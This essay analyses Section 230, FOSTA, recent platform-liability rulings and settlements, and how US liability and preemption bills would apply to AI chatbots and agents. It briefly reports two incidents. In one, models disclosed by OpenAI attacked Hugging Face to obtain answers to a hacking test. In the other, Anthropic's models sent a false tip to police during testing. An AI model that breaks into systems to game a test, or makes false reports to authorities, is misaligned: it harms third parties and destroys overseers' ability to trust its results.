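Congress took up the Boston judges' suggestion two years later. The Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act, known as FOSTA, passed the House by 388 to 25 and the Senate by 97 to 2. Wyden was one of the two senators who voted against it. The act added Section 230's exceptions for sex trafficking and the promotion of prostitution, and made it a federal crime to run a website to promote prostitution.

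In 2021 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that prosecutors had brought the new charge once and that no victim had won damages under the provision attached to it. Prosecutors told the auditors that they had other charges that worked. The Justice Department had used existing laws to seize Backpage days before the president signed the bill. The trade had scattered to other sites, many of them hosted abroad, where evidence was harder to get.

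FOSTA changed what companies did much faster than it changed what courts did. Craigslist closed its personal advertisements within days of the Senate vote, rather than risk liability for the few that broke the law. In a 2020 survey by Hacking//Hustling, a group of sex workers and their allies, 72% of the 98 online respondents reported greater financial insecurity, and about a third reported more violence from clients. The group recruited through its own networks, so the percentages are not estimates for sex workers in general, and it could not separate FOSTA's effects from those of Backpage's closure. The results are still consistent with companies doing as Craigslist did and dropping a service when that is cheaper than working out which part of it has become illegal.

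FOSTA shows that Congress can correct an early immunity. But it came 22 years after Section 230, in response to unusually shocking facts, and it is the only time Congress has substantially narrowed that immunity.

Other attempts have failed. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the EARN IT Act in 2020, 2022 and 2023, but the full Senate never voted on it. The act would have removed Section 230's protection against certain claims over child sexual abuse material. President Trump vetoed the annual defence bill in December 2020 partly because it did not repeal Section 230, and Congress overrode the veto. In 2024 the Republican chair and senior Democrat of the House Energy and Commerce Committee proposed ending Section 230 at the end of 2025 to force technology companies to negotiate a replacement, but their bill did not pass. In December 2025 Senators Lindsey Graham and Dick Durbin proposed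 repealing the section two years after their bill's enactment. Fight for the Future still asks supporters to lobby against such efforts through its *Bad Internet Bills* campaign.

Brad Carson's account of stagnation, in which the first law gives an industry the power to block the second, explains some of this, since large platforms do lobby. But members of Congress also disagree about what is wrong with the law. Republicans have mostly complained that platforms take down too much, and Democrats that they leave up too much. Even without lobbying, a majority could agree that the law is bad and still not agree on an amendment.

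A sunset clause tries to prompt Congress to act by making a law expire if Congress does nothing. Rozenshtein suggests that judges could create similar pressure by reading Section 230 narrowly. Large companies would then lose protection they value and have to ask Congress for a clearer law, which they are better able to do than trafficking victims. He admits that the wait for a new law could be very disruptive, especially for small services, and that Congress might not act.

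### Correction by the courts

Judges have been narrowing the law, though not as part of any such plan. In 2017 three young men in Wisconsin died when their car hit a tree at 113 miles an hour. One of them had been using a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed, and many users believed that the app would reward them for passing 100. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) a federal appeals court in California allowed the parents of two of the men to sue. The parents accused Snap of making a dangerous product and did not ask it to edit or remove anyone's messages. A manufacturer's duty to design safely is separate from publishing. Lawyers have since framed many complaints against social media companies as claims about design.

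*Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) went further. TikTok's algorithm had recommended a "blackout challenge" video to Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old in Pennsylvania, who died trying to copy it. The Supreme Court had recently reasoned that a platform's choices in compiling a feed can be its own expression, protected by the First Amendment. The appeals court in Philadelphia concluded that the recommendation was therefore TikTok's own speech rather than information from "another" information content provider. This reasoning is uncomfortably close to the Prodigy decision, because it again makes a company responsible for others' posts if it chooses among them. In 2025 the appeals court in Virginia that decided *Zeran* reached the opposite result about Facebook's algorithm.

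The latest change concerns when a company can use the defence. Thousands of people, school districts and states have sued Meta in a combined federal case, alleging that Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive behaviour in children. The trial judge ruled that Section 230 barred some of the claims and let others proceed. Meta appealed immediately. Parties in federal court normally have to wait until a case is over to appeal. The privacy group EPIC explains that they could otherwise prolong the case by appealing every ruling. Courts make an exception for a few rights that a trial would destroy, such as a government official's immunity from being sued at all. Meta argued that Section 230 gives online services such a right.

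On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit (2026), which had decided *Lemmon*, held that Section 230 is a defence to liability and does not give companies a right to avoid trial. A company that loses on the defence before trial can appeal after the trial. Meta relied on the clause providing that "no cause of action may be brought" under inconsistent state law. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen read the clause as ordinary preemption, partly because of its history. The negotiators who added it after the House vote described their changes as "minor modifications", which would not be an accurate description of a new right to avoid trial. She wrote that Congress uses plain words when it wants to grant that right. One antitrust statute, for example, expressly spares defendants "the cost, burden, and risk of discovery and trial".

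The Ninth Circuit's ruling dismayed defenders of Section 230. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) argues that the law's real benefit was getting bogus cases thrown out as early as possible. Sophia Cope's *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, warns that small services will now have to pay to fight suits that Section 230 ultimately bars, and will delete users' posts to avoid such suits.

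The worry about cost is reasonable, as Veoh shows, but the ruling takes away less than Techdirt's headline suggests. A trial judge can still dismiss a case under Section 230 at the outset. If the judge refuses, the company no longer gets an automatic early appeal, but it can still ask permission for one. Meta asked for permission on one group of claims and did not get it, and it never asked on the claims in this appeal. The Tenth Circuit, the only other appeals court to have squarely decided the question, reached the same conclusion in 2016. The Ninth Circuit also left open how far Section 230 bars the claims themselves, and the trial judge had called the law "a fairly significant limitation" on them.

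A Los Angeles jury found on 25 March 2026 that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child, a day after a verdict against Meta in New Mexico (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). Meta asked the Los Angeles judge to throw out the verdict under Section 230, arguing that the woman was addicted to other users' content and not to the platform (Law360, *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). The judge refused (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and both companies had appealed by mid-July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

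Most of the other prominent cases have ended in settlements. Meta settled with a school district in May, avoiding the first trial of a school's claims (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Sidesteps School Social Media Lawsuit*, 2026). In August, sixteen days after the Ninth Circuit's ruling, it agreed to pay 47 states $17 billion and add protections for children, ending a trial already under way (PBS News, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put the sum at up to $18 billion and noted that the deal needed a court's approval. A second Los Angeles trial stopped in November when Snap settled with two teenagers, who had already settled with Meta, TikTok and YouTube (Reuters, *Snap settles with two teens during trial testing claims social media caused*, 2026).

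Section 230 did not stop the states from getting a $17 billion settlement from Meta thirty years after the law passed, even though Congress had not amended it since FOSTA. But a settlement binds only its parties and sets no precedent. Courts have not yet resolved whether Section 230 covers the design of a feed, and the appeal from the $6 million Los Angeles verdict may do more to answer that question than the Meta settlement.

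## How far AI resembles the online services of 1996, and what current AI bills would fix in law

Section 230 plainly protects Facebook from some lawsuits, though Meta's lawyers argue over the limits of that protection. An AI company can't be sure the law protects it from any lawsuits, because protection depends on what its system did.

Suppose a dentist loses patients because of a false story that she stole drugs from her clinic, and she sues. *Section 230 Won't Protect ChatGPT* (Perault, 2023) lists three questions a judge would ask under Section 230(c)(1). Is the defendant a provider or user of an online service? Does the claim treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of the story? Did the story come from another information content provider? The defence fails if the answer to any of these questions is no.

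### Who wrote the story about the dentist

Suppose a user has a chatbot write the false story about the dentist and then posts it on a forum. If the dentist sues the forum, the forum wins because the story came from someone else, and that person's use of a chatbot doesn't change the forum's defence. The dentist can sue the user, who is responsible for the lie at least "in part" because he asked for it.

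Section 230(c)(1) protects users as well as services, and in *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006) the California Supreme Court applied it to a woman who had reposted another person's article. A user who believed a chatbot's false answer and copied it onto a forum could argue that the answer came from "another" provider, the AI company. If that argument succeeded, the dentist would have to sue the AI company, which never posted anything on the forum. A forum that runs its own chatbot has a weaker defense, because it would struggle to argue that the bot's posts came from someone else.

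The story could also appear in an AI summary at the top of a search page, because the software has mixed up articles about two dentists. The law has long protected search engines when they show extracts from other people's pages. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a man sued because Google's preview of a legal digest showed his name right after the words "indecency with a child", which belonged to a different case. A federal appeals court in Cincinnati held that Section 230 protected Google. But an AI summary consists of new sentences. Perault thinks a court might still protect AI that only ranks results or highlights passages in them, but doubts that it would protect AI that drafts a summary.

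The argument for protecting the summary is that the algorithm is neutral, because it treats every page alike and takes all its raw material from other people. Courts have accepted similar arguments for other tools. Under *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a service becomes a developer of content only if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. On that test, a search company has a decent defence if a newspaper accused the dentist and the summary repeated the accusation accurately. Its defence is poor if the pages were true and the summary was false, because the software added the only unlawful element. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google in 2025, alleging that an AI summary made this kind of error by reporting that the state's attorney general was suing the company.

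Section 230 is least likely to apply when a chatbot invents a story in reply to an innocent question. When Marketplace asked Christopher Cox about a law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of harassing a student, he answered that Section 230 "clearly would not protect that" (*Section 230 co-author says the law doesn’t protect AI chatbots*, 2023). A few months later, Ron Wyden and Cox (2023) wrote in *The authors of Section 230* that the law does not protect anyone who creates content even in part, and that generative AI applications "by definition, create content".

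The views of two former sponsors in 2023 do not bind a judge, but the statute's text supports them better here than in the dispute over distributor liability, because the definition of an information content provider has included the words "in whole or in part" from the start. Justice Neil Gorsuch said something similar during the *Gonzalez* argument, noting that AI now writes poetry and polemics, which goes beyond "picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content", the tasks that the statute's definitions list. He then said "Let's assume that's right" and returned to recommendations, the subject of the case, so his remark is a weak sign of how the Supreme Court would rule, though commentators often cite it as one.

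AI companies have shown little confidence in Section 230 as a defence. OpenAI did not rely on it when Mark Walters, a Georgia radio host, sued because ChatGPT had told a journalist that Walters was accused of embezzlement. OpenAI won in 2025 under ordinary defamation law because the journalist had not believed the story, the company had warned users about errors, and Walters had lost nothing as a result. A company without Section 230 still has many ways to win, although it may have to pay for more of the lawsuit first.

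Character.AI did not raise Section 230 as a defence when it asked the court to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued over the design of the company's chatbot after her 14-year-old son, who had had long conversations with it, killed himself. In May 2025 the judge ruled that the app could count as a product and let the claim proceed, treating it as a claim about design defects rather than expression, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families. No jury decided whether the product was defective, and no appeals court reviewed the judge's ruling.

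### When an AI agent breaks into a computer

AI agents carry out tasks by operating software themselves, and some have harmed people without publishing anything. OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, an AI startup, to get the answers to a test of their hacking ability, according to Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill*. If an agent broke into the dentist's computer and copied her patients' records, her claim would be over the break-in and would not treat anyone as a publisher or speaker, so Section 230(c)(1) would not apply. Section 230 also would not stop a federal prosecutor, because it does not affect federal criminal law.

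Someone harmed by an AI agent might still have nobody to sue. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, the main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own, and it is unclear whether the developer or the business using the agent should be held responsible. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, thinks an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable".

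Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, was more hopeful about civil cases. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that he told a Senate subcommittee the common law is flexible enough for new situations, and that state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's powers over unfair practices could both apply. Both views can be right if everyone was careful. The dentist would not have to prove intent in a negligence claim, but she would have to show that somebody failed to take reasonable care. If an agent does something that careful companies could not have prevented, she loses under both bodies of law. Many states also limit negligence claims for purely financial losses. Ohm encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, which would remove the need to prove carelessness.

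### The Prodigy problem and AI

Wyden and Cox wrote that 2023 was "very much like 1995", when they also faced the unknown. This is a fair description of Congress. Cox said the senators who questioned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in May 2023 reminded him of the 1990s, when both parties were trying to understand something new. Volume is also a problem again, because no company can read everything its chatbot writes.

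But in 1995 Congress was reacting to a ruling that made Prodigy's liability stricter because it had tried to remove bad posts. Ordinary liability law does not penalize AI companies for precautions in this way. If a company trains its chatbot not to accuse people of crimes, it can cite that training as evidence of reasonable care. Safety testing comes closest to Prodigy's predicament, because a company that finds that its model can break into computers has created a record that a plaintiff could use against it. Even so, manufacturers have a duty to test their products, so ignorance would protect an AI company less than it protected CompuServe.

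The costs of litigation are a better reason for shielding AI companies from liability than any similarity between AI and Prodigy. In 2023 Perault, who now leads AI policy at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, predicted that without protection companies would deploy language models only where they could bear the legal risk, and that startups would suffer most. He thought complete immunity was too generous and suggested a narrow version that would expire after two years, with government-funded committees studying the effects in the meantime.

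Congress did not pass it, and companies put language models into search engines, phones and office software anyway, so his broad prediction about deployment looks too pessimistic. His prediction about startups is harder to judge because, as he noted, governments seldom measure the harm from not acting, and no one has a record of the products that small companies decided not to build.

### What the liability bills would settle

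The simplest proposals would write into law that Section 230 does not cover AI. A 2023 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would withdraw the protection from a service whenever a claim involves its "use or provision" of generative AI. The bill would change little for a libel that an AI invented. It would matter more to a forum that uses AI to translate its users' posts, because the forum might lose its protection for a libel that a user wrote and the software translated faithfully. Hawley tried to pass the bill without a recorded vote in December 2023, but Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected.

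The AI LEAD Act would go further and create a new right to sue. Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* describes it as a federal product liability law for AI. According to Drug & Device Law (2025), a blog by lawyers who defend manufacturers, a plaintiff could sue on four grounds: careless design, careless failure to warn, breach of an express promise, and strict liability for a defect that makes the product unreasonably dangerous.

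Under the AI LEAD Act, individuals and state attorneys general could sue. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that a business deploying somebody else's AI would be liable if it misused the system or changed it without permission, but could ask to be dropped from the case if the developer was available and solvent. The contents of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* also list a title on "unconscionable liability limitations", which addresses the licence terms that have helped to keep American law on faulty software undeveloped.

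Congress would be settling many questions early. The bill's definition of AI includes software that uses algorithms to make or assist decisions, which covers many programs that few people would call AI. Drug & Device Law also objects to the bill's findings, which state as fact that chatbots exploited teenagers who then died, although no court had ruled on liability in those cases. The objection has merit, but Cox and Wyden acted on a single trial court's decision, and a Congress that always waited for verdicts would wait a long time because defendants in this field settle.

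Two proposals from autumn 2026 deal with agents. Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, want to make developers and operators criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). When he announced the plan, Hawley said developers would answer for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. Stanciuc describes the developer's duty as putting reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills, which is closer to negligence. The difference matters to the dentist because a developer that made an ordinary mistake would escape liability under a recklessness test.

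Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October. Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Developers would be strictly liable, meaning they would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. This would give the dentist someone to sue in the case that worried Weil.

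Strict liability requires Congress to predict the least, although it sounds like the most drastic choice. Legislators would decide who pays and leave companies to work out how to prevent the harm. It would also weaken companies' reason to avoid testing, since they would be liable whether or not they knew of a danger. The main objection is that a careful developer would pay for harm it could not have prevented, including some that its customers were better placed to stop. Large companies can insure themselves against that cost or absorb it, but it is uncertain whether small ones could afford insurance.

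### What the preemption bills would settle

President Trump has asked for one federal AI standard instead of fifty state ones since at least November 2025 (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). That December, he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and tied some federal funding to states' compliance. But an executive order cannot override state law by itself, so the decision remains with Congress. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the moratorium that the Senate rejected in July 2025 with the Great American AI Act, which Trahan and the California Republican Jay Obernolte released as a draft in June 2026. Supporters of temporary preemption cite the Internet Tax Freedom Act as precedent.

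| | 2025 moratorium | June 2026 draft | Internet Tax Freedom Act (1998) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ten years, later cut to five | Three years | Three years |
| What states could not do | Restrict or regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions | Specifically regulate the development of AI models | Impose new taxes on internet access, or discriminatory taxes on online sales |
| What states kept | General laws, and laws that help AI | General laws, common-law remedies, and laws on the use of AI | Access taxes they already collected |
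| What Congress offered in exchange | Almost nothing | Published safety plans, outside audits and incident reports | A commission to study the subject |
| What happened | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 | The sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 | Congress made the access-tax ban permanent in 2016 |

The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office states that the June draft "expressly does not preempt" common-law remedies. The dentist could therefore still sue for defamation or negligence, and Megan Garcia could still have sued over a defective product. Brad Carson's complaint that preemption amounts to immunity does not fit this draft. Ball (2025) had already combined preemption with tort law in a model statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, which set a three-year "learning period" free of state AI rules and promised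 to "clarify and reinforce the common law".

A clause that preserves common-law liability does not protect every common-law suit. The federal car safety act had such a clause, but in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) the Supreme Court still blocked a negligence suit over a missing airbag, because the suit conflicted with a federal rule that let manufacturers choose among safety devices. An AI company that had passed its federal audit could try the same argument, which would be easier to make if federal regulators had deliberately left companies a choice of safety measures.

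The draft does contain one real immunity, which protects auditors from lawsuits over losses caused by AI models they have audited. This could matter a good deal, since Bullock argues that auditors whom AI companies choose and pay will compete by being undemanding. He thinks that under Illinois's audit law, only the uncertain prospect of a lawsuit would discourage companies from hiring an auditor who would approve anything. The draft would instead rely on federal licences, which the government could revoke if an auditor lacked independence.

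The draft would take much more power from state legislatures than from state courts. Bullock expects judges to assess a state law by its practical effect, whatever its stated subject. He cites *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court would not let California control slaughterhouses by banning the sale of their meat. Under that approach, the draft would displace the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. It would also almost certainly displace a Texas ban on developing AI intended to produce child sexual abuse material, and possibly chatbot child safety laws that a company could obey only by changing how it trains its model.

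A three-year measure may end up lasting longer. Cox and Wyden also sponsored the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which Congress extended in 2001, 2004 and 2007 and several times after that. Its ban on taxing internet access lapsed in November 2003, but Congress renewed it thirteen months later and made the renewal retroactive. States that already taxed internet access could at first continue, but they lost that right in 2020.

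The precedent is a reason to doubt expiry dates, but it is probably a poor guide to what Congress would do about AI. Few voters want a tax on their internet connection, so members of Congress risked little by voting to renew the ban. Preempting state AI laws is much less popular with legislators, as the 99–1 vote showed. The stronger objection to the draft, which Bullock makes, is that during its three years it would block the state laws of 2027, 2028 and 2029. He expects those laws to be more ambitious than the present ones because the risks will be greater and harder to deny. He also fears that a framework adequate for 2026 could stay in place indefinitely, because Congress finds it so hard to pass another.

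Under the June draft, the preemption clause would expire after three years, but the federal duties would continue as a floor, a national minimum that states could exceed. Some lawmakers want a floor from the beginning. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wrote a draft that would override state AI laws only where they conflict with it, according to Reed Smith's *Federal AI activity and the growing tension over state preemption*. Her draft would also give AI developers a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm, as Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) explains.

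Trahan has moved the same way. In July she was an original cosponsor of Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, which would set uniform national rules on audits, incident reports and catastrophic risk to avoid a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In November she changed course with revisions that move the bill towards a federal floor. Under a federal floor, companies would lose the single set of rules they want, but a mistake by Congress would do less lasting damage because states could add what the federal law left out.

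### The position in December 2026

The White House has begun to talk about liability as an alternative to regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that "the best way to guarantee safety is that the creators are liable" (quoted at greater length in Stanciuc). David Sacks, formerly the president's AI adviser, also argues that existing liability law works better than new rules. On 9 October the administration's AI task force told companies to report incidents and repair any harm, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a false tip to the police during testing.

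This is close to Public Knowledge's position of 2023, though the two have little else in common. It is hard to reconcile with the partial shield for developers in the White House framework of March 2026. It also depends on existing law applying to the companies, which is doubtful for agents. The safety commitments that AI executives signed on 29 September do not make up for this, since Trump called them "morally binding" and they give an injured person no right to sue.

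Congress has passed none of these bills. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Any that have not passed by 3 January 2027 will expire with this Congress, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Durbin is retiring, so the AI LEAD Act would then also need a new Democratic sponsor in the Senate.

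Democrats, who will control both chambers, have proposals ready. On the day Trahan released the CLAIM Act draft, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework for catastrophic AI risks, as Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported. At Hawley's hearing a week earlier, Democrats focused on mandatory safety standards, while most Republicans talked about competition with China. Those differences make a broad law hard to pass over a veto. A narrow bill on hacking by AI agents has better prospects. It already has a Republican sponsor, and the president would find it awkward to veto because his own Treasury secretary says that the creators should be liable.
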